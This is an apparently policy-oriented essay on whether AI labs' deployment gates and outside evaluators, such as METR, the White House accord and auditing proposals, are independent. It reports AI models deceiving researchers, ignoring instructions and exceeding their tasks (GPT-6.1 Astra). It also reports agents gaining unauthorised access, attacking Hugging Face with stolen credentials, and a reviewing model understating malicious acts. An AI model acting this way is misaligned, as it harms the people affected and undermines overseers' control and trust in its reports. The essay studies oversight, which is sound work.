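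The monitoring rules that followed are closer to a gate. If OpenAI's system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". They don't have to prove that the model is dangerous, whereas NASA's managers demanded that engineers worried about *Columbia* prove the shuttle was unsafe. The rules are weaker because people still have to pause the activity, and some of them belong to the research team whose work would stop.

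#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. During internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which is based on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Jain said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

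A gate could have produced the decision to scrap Astra 6.1, since by then OpenAI required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use them internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes the same kind of testing among its safeguards. But OpenAI's framework bases its thresholds on what a model can do, and there is no published deception score at which a release must stop. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

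The cost was limited because OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra only that month. A harder test would involve a model that OpenAI needed in order to catch up with a competitor.

#### Anthropic's delayed training run

In August 2026 Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its published 186-page report. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

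Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it seems to have been his own choice. He deserves credit for that, because waiting is expensive. But a chief executive who can order a delay can usually also end it early, and his successor might never order one.

### Doubts among the staff

On November 24, six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

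The report doesn't establish what share of employees hold these views, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But if the doubts are common, a safety review that applies only at release will miss much of the danger, since a company's staff may keep using a model it has decided not to sell.

Employees without a formal role in the decision may also influence it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused in August. AI labs compete for a small number of skilled people, so threatening to leave gives employees some influence. The threat works best for researchers the company badly wants to keep, who aren't necessarily the ones who know most about a model's dangers.

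### Commercial pressure or rank?

Most of the evidence from the labs concerns commercial pressure. OpenAI's executives reportedly cited a release date when they turned down the two employees, and Robinson described constant haste. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The company suggested that this account was unfair. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, so a late model could now cost their leaders a lot of money.

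Rank still mattered in the dispute over monitoring, because the employees could not make the executives act on the warning. But this was ordinary managerial authority. There is no sign that the employees feared for their jobs, which would make it patronage, or that anyone trusted a famous researcher's judgment over the evidence. There is also no public evidence that friendships changed a release decision at any of the three labs.

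The lack of evidence proves little because nobody has looked for it. Ethics board members and Boeing's certifiers have answered surveys about pressure, but no comparable survey of people who assess AI models has been published. A lab could ask its evaluators whether they had ever softened a finding and, if so, whether a deadline, a manager or a respected colleague was the reason. The answers would help it choose a remedy, since a longer testing period would relieve deadline pressure but do little to reduce deference to a founder.

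### Do the gates have the protections that worked elsewhere?

Four of the protections that helped reviewers in other fields apply directly to a deployment gate. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are again based mainly on their 2025 rules.

| Protection | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release by default | Yes at High and Critical, but the chief executive can accept the risk | Yes in 2025, relaxed in 2026 | Yes, until an internal body accepts the safety case |
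| Separate reporting line | Weak below the board | Partial: the board and trust receive the reports | Weak: internal bodies only |
| Written overrides | Partial: internal records | Partial: internal records | Unclear |
| Job security | Weak: one-year terms | Unclear | Unclear |

Blocking release by default is the labs' strongest protection on paper, and in August it seems to have slowed Astra. But it protects the public only from models that the lab submits for review. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so the safety of this exemption depends on the group's independence. Under certain conditions OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have to announce the change and stay more protective than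 the competitor, but one lab's decision could still lead another to relax its requirements for release.

OpenAI's safety reviewers are less independent than the US Navy's submarine reviewers because they report to the chief executive, who has to deliver the product and also decides who reviews the next one. Anthropic's 2025 rules were somewhat better, because a second person had to agree with the chief executive and the board had to see the reports before the company went ahead. OpenAI could get much of the benefit of independent review by having the board committee appoint the Safety Advisory Group and receive each recommendation at the same time as the chief executive.

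OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It has also committed to publishing its reasons for releasing a major model, but not the group's recommendation, so a reader of *Path to Astra* can't tell whether the reviewers were confident, divided or overruled. Adding one sentence to each safety report on whether the chief executive followed the group's advice would let outsiders tell an override from an ordinary approval.

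Job security is the hardest protection to judge from outside. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, which leaves them more exposed than a tenured professor on a biosafety committee, though AI safety researchers can often find work at another lab. Studies of banks suggest that a risk officer's standing matters more than whether the post exists, and a member may not have time to gain much standing in a year. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach of its safety framework, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed anonymous reports. California law also forbids large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. That ban can be hard to enforce when the employer gives another reason for its action. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, which may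 have made others more careful about what they disclose. None of these rules requires OpenAI's chief executive to reappoint a group member who has recommended against a release.

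## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI labs?

Outside evaluators of AI labs are only partly independent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says it takes no funding from the leading labs. But a lab usually chooses its evaluators, agrees with them which questions they may study, and controls much of what they see and publish. An evaluator that hopes to get access again has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

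In late 2026, outsiders review the labs' work in three main ways, all of them voluntary. Governments test some models before release. Some labs open records and offices to evaluators for a limited time, and several chief executives want to embed evaluators in their companies for longer. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31.

### Government testing and a phone call

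In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump was about to extend this testing with an executive order. Under a leaked draft, a developer could choose to give the government and "trusted partners" up to 90 days with a powerful new model before release, to find and fix software flaws the model might exploit. The order would not create a licensing requirement, according to the draft.

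The White House called off the signing of the order on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning. An official said Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order. The article's summary mentions "a few last-minute calls", but Sacks's is the only one it describes. He purportedly passed on a worry in the AI industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing and help China catch up.

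The call may not have been decisive. Another source told reporters that Trump simply "hates regulation". Presidents can take advice from anyone they like, and the objections had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that a 90-day wait is a real drawback, and that the government's testing centre might not have the staff to review every model. Six models had come out in one recent three-month period. The private call was a problem mainly because the officials who had drafted the order had no chance to respond.

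Trump signed a new version on June 2, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Since the industry was already pressing for a shorter period, the cut can't be attributed to Sacks's call alone. But lobbying over the rules can do more damage than lobbying over a single case, because losing 60 days affects every model the government reviews, while a product director who talks an evaluator into softening a report affects only one.

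Outsiders also can't judge how well protected the government's reviewers are. In August the White House said it had finished the framework for these reviews but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Groups from both the left and the right asked for its release. And labs can refuse voluntary testing. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

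### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It committed the companies to adopt internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls were working, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

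The accord set no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to the following dates, which come from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
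| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Industrial plants in Gujarat once chose and paid their pollution auditors too, but those auditors at least had to be certified. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

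A company has to hire its auditor a month before its standards are due. There is no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company can meet the December hiring deadline by signing a contract. The company also writes the standards that the auditor checks, so a lab with undemanding standards could pass easily. HBOS's risk staff did a similarly limited check when they tested only whether the Corporate Division had followed its own lending procedure.

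The board committee is the most promising part of the accord. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the financial crisis, and an auditor whose report goes to directors is harder for a chief executive to ignore. How much this helps will depend on whether directors receive the auditor's unedited report or a version that managers have edited.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other". The HBOS division heads who approved each other's loans had a reason to be lenient. AI labs compete fiercely, so they might instead be too harsh on one another, but they would all benefit from a low common standard.

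### METR's investigation of OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out the terms of the investigation along with the findings, and shows in unusual detail what an invited evaluator can and can't do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them under contract.

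| | What the investigators had | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI over three visits | OpenAI had to invite them back each time |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | No direct access to OpenAI's systems, or to the main model involved |
| People | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers | Staff were still working on OpenAI's own investigation |
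| Money | About $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models | No payment, under METR's own policy |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms in general | OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

#### What OpenAI let them see

For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built this set and reported that it was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had chosen these with a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board.

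The investigators tested the larger set by picking 100 random messages and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on that message board during the attack. Duke's outside reviewers, by contrast, didn't learn what the university was holding back. But METR's result could have been much weaker if OpenAI had stopped after the two days it originally planned. OpenAI deserves credit for continuing, but another company might have stopped.

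#### What they could not ask

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. All seven concerned the models, the test or the agents' conduct. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. They also couldn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which METR had wanted such investigations to cover.

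OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from June 26 to July 13. The company had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May and continued to compromise its own systems after July 13, but the investigation covered neither. OpenAI said it chose the dates because a model first gained administrator access to the relevant system on June 26 and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. METR was not free to check the first claim, but its evidence supported the second.

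The resulting account describes in detail what the agents did but includes little about how OpenAI was managing them. Two employees had reportedly sent a warning to executives. An investigator of a plane crash would want to know about a warning like that, but METR's seven questions didn't cover it.

#### Who read the evidence

METR's reliance on OpenAI's own model was a larger problem for its independence than the free credits it received. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used the credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had been running about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The credits themselves look like the most obvious threat, and *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) includes the $400,000 figure in its summary, but credits can't pay salaries and METR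 got nothing it could keep.

Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to try to add malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up didn't make clear that the attempt was malicious. When the investigators had Sol review the episode again, it suggested the first account might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was. They found no specific case of Sol lying but said they could not rule it out.

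A competitor's model would have been a more independent reader, but OpenAI would have had to put its confidential records on a competitor's computers. An evaluator could avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on a computer inside the lab. Such a model would probably be a less capable reader, but the investigators could have compared its conclusions with Sol's on a sample of transcripts.

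#### What they could publish

The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

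In an unusually open footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims.

Tirole's model of collusion describes much the same problem. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it badly wants something that only the lab can provide, such as access to the next incident. Refusing payment therefore removes only one kind of dependence. METR wants access in order to make AI safer, which is a more public-spirited motive than an auditor's desire for a fee, but the effect on a report's wording could be similar. Outsiders can't tell how much the wording changed, but a board committee could find out by comparing METR's drafts with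 the published report.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted labs to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has, which investigates US air crashes without needing the airline's permission, and suggested that the law should require access after serious incidents if companies won't offer it.

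METR has also reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer who has read the removed passages can at least tell the public whether they affect the report's conclusions.

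### Personal ties in a small field

METR's staff had personal and professional links to the labs. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of METR's lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from leading labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

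In its reply, METR addresses the most serious version of the concern, that an investigator would be examining a company whose foundation their spouse was helping to run. It doesn't give the date when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the position, which a full disclosure would include. Curi reports no evidence that the marriage affected any finding, but people usually disclose such ties because outsiders can't see their effects.

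The rules for ethics boards would be stricter from now on. Because of the spouse's post, an investigator in this position could not fill an IRB's unaffiliated seat in a review of OpenAI today, but could still serve as an ordinary member and recuse themselves when a conflict arose.

A move from a lab to an evaluator creates a weaker tie, and it brings knowledge that METR needs. A former Anthropic employee knows how a lab trains its models and where problems are likely to be. But that person may have friends at Anthropic and may still own shares in it, which would be a direct financial interest. A move in the other direction could be more harmful, because an evaluator who hopes to join a lab has a reason to impress the people under review. HBOS's risk directors were in a similar position when they hoped to be promoted elsewhere in the bank.

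Curi also reports that critics have singled out evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. If shared beliefs bias these evaluators, they may well lean towards finding danger. A lab can't assume this will cancel out any friendly bias from personal ties, because the two biases may affect different people and different questions. Some White House officials and AI executives would prefer other evaluators. One option is an established company such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Such a company might have fewer friends in the labs, but it would have more reason to want them as clients.

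### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the lab employees who answer its questions. On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

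Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees and an advisory council. They deny leaking a story to *The Information* about AI designs that might be harder to monitor, and describe three rather different situations.

- Korbak says that communicating closely with METR was part of his job, and that OpenAI was still working out its policies for an investigation without precedent. He tried to follow the rules as they stood.
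- Balesni was discussing with people outside OpenAI how companies could jointly commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI's IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but they didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

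OpenAI responded the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

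Korbak's case matters most for outside evaluation. Wang's, as she describes it, has little to do with evaluators. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak says they were still developing. Both could be partly true, because a company can have a clear general rule about confidential information but no rule about what its contact may tell an investigator the company has invited. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether Korbak broke an important rule, broke a trivial one or did what his job required.

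The dismissals could weaken outside review even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the employees. Others whom OpenAI asks to work with an evaluator may now answer only the exact question and copy in a lawyer. The letter says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, although its writers have an obvious interest in saying so. They also worry that OpenAI will use the affair to justify cutting METR's access. OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing rules for contact with evaluators, as the letter asks. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, could also ask someone outside management to review the evidence.

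### When is private contact a safeguard?

Private contact can protect a review or corrupt it. Someone who privately corrects a false record is acting outside the review's procedure, so acting outside it doesn't by itself make contact corrupt. More useful questions are what information the two people exchange and whether they would be willing to tell the others involved.

Here are three hypothetical calls from a lab employee to an evaluator. In the first, the employee warns that the dataset leaves out a batch of test runs. This is a safeguard because it helps the evaluator see what the lab's managers would see. In the second, the employee describes a secret training method unrelated to the evaluator's questions. This is a breach of confidence, even if the employee meant no harm. In the third, the employee asks the evaluator to describe an attack as "unexpected" instead of "malicious". This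 is lobbying, even though the employee reveals no secret.

The hardest case is a warning about a danger outside the agreed scope. Suppose an OpenAI employee in contact with METR had known of a serious failure in the company's systems a week after the investigation's cut-off date. Telling METR might have served the purpose of having an investigator but broken the company's rules. California's ban on retaliation might not protect the employee, because it covers reports to the authorities and METR is a private evaluator. Boeing's certifiers apparently kept quiet about an alarming test even though they were free to report it. An employee who has to guess whether a conversation is allowed is even less likely to speak.

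A lab could settle most of these questions before an investigation starts. It could list the secrets that employees must never share, let them discuss anything else relevant to safety, and have both sides keep a short record of their contacts. Disputed requests could go to a board committee. Managers shouldn't sit in on every conversation, because some employees will not contradict a manager who is listening. Keeping a record may discourage a few people too, but it would give an honest employee a defence against a later accusation.

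### Proposed standards for auditors

Several groups have proposed rules to make evaluators more independent than the accord requires. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors get deep access to confidential information and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and its safety decisions. Such audits would cover what METR had to leave out.

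The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. METR, for example, relied on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, though METR saw no sign of redaction. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for advanced AI in general. At Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements. At Level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

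The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It appeared on September 18, after the heads of several companies had called for embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman had pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The letter sets five conditions:

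1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Labs don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
2. Labs embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak directly to the board, and labs can redact their reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security or privacy.
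4. Labs don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding continues after they report them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees doing similar work, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

METR's investigation would have met some of these conditions. OpenAI did not own METR or pay for its findings, and METR disclosed the terms. But OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the investigators had to ask for data that an employee might have looked up. Given the footnote about relationships, the fourth condition matters most, because a lab can retaliate by not inviting an evaluator back. A fixed term of, say, two years would weaken that threat while the term lasted.

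Embedded evaluators who spend a year beside a lab's staff will learn far more than METR could in six days, but they may come to share the staff's goals, as the risk staff in HBOS's divisions did. None of the five conditions requires evaluators to rotate. In an October article for Just Security, Evelyn Aswad also raised "inconvenient questions" about independent evaluation, with Anthropic's scheme in mind.

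The table compares the accord with the two proposals on the features that the Gujarat experiment changed, and on conflicts of interest.

| | White House accord | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Evaluator Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The company | The company, under standard terms meant to stop it shopping for a lenient auditor | The company, which should use several evaluators |
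| Who pays | Presumably the company | Calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company | Open, but pay can't depend on findings and funding must survive bad news |
| Who checks the auditor | Not specified | An "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation | Other evaluators, by publishing disagreements |
| Conflicts of interest | Not specified | Disclosure of financial ties; waiting periods between lab and audit jobs | Disclosure; no ownership or other significant business |

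Under both proposals, the company still chooses its auditor, which is the largest difference from Gujarat. Standard terms would help, because a lab couldn't reward an evaluator for accepting a narrower scope, but it could still pick the evaluator it expected to be most lenient. A ban on payments that depend on findings has a similar weakness, because a lab can pay every auditor the same flat fee and still decide whom to hire next year after reading this year's report.

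*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes the stronger check on evaluators, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. Repeat checks like Gujarat's could involve rerunning some of an AI auditor's tests or rereading a sample of its transcripts. Disagreement between embedded evaluators is a less dependable check, because they may all rely on the same lab for access and may never examine the same question.

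The forum's letter also cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, and its early adoption by evaluators including METR. If every evaluator insists on the same access and publication rights, a lab can't get weaker terms by choosing a different one. This fails if the lab can find a competent evaluator who will accept less, and the accord does not require its auditors to follow AEF-1 or any other standard. One simple improvement would be for the White House to set minimum terms before the companies sign their contracts.

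Many of the people who made these proposals work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR, and would gain work or access if labs adopted the proposals. This is a reason to have someone else write the final rules, though the proposals are so specific because these people have dealt with labs' restrictions.

### Are there enough independent experts?

The main practical objection to strict rules is that there are too few experts. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. A rule that excluded everyone with a tie might leave only auditors who don't understand the models they are evaluating. Duke's committees show how badly a review can go when none of the reviewers can check the statistics.

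How many qualified auditors a conflict-of-interest rule excludes depends on which ties it counts. As an invented example, suppose that 300 people could lead a serious audit, and that each of the six companies in the accord has close ties to a random 30% of them. A rule that excluded anyone close to any of the six would leave about 35 people (300 × 0.7⁶), while a rule that excluded only people close to the lab under review would leave 210. The first rule would probably exclude fewer people in practice, since the same well-connected people tend to have ties to several labs. The second rule would let someone with shares in one lab audit its competitor, and that auditor might want the competitor to look bad.

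The research on Spanish promotions and NIH grants supports the narrower rule, since the harm came mainly from close ties, and reviewers with more distant ties brought useful knowledge. For AI audits, this suggests excluding the lab's shareholders, its recent employees and the spouses of its staff, but not everyone who has met its researchers at conferences or holds similar views about AI. People with close ties could still explain technical points to the auditors without helping to write the conclusions.

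Some of the evaluation work doesn't need AI researchers. An experienced financial or security auditor can check whether a lab followed its release procedure, who approved an exception and whether the board saw the reviewers' advice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could form consortia to cover the range of skills. The scarce AI researchers could then concentrate on how the models behave, and a separate team could recheck a random sample of their work if the lab kept the original records and let that team see them.
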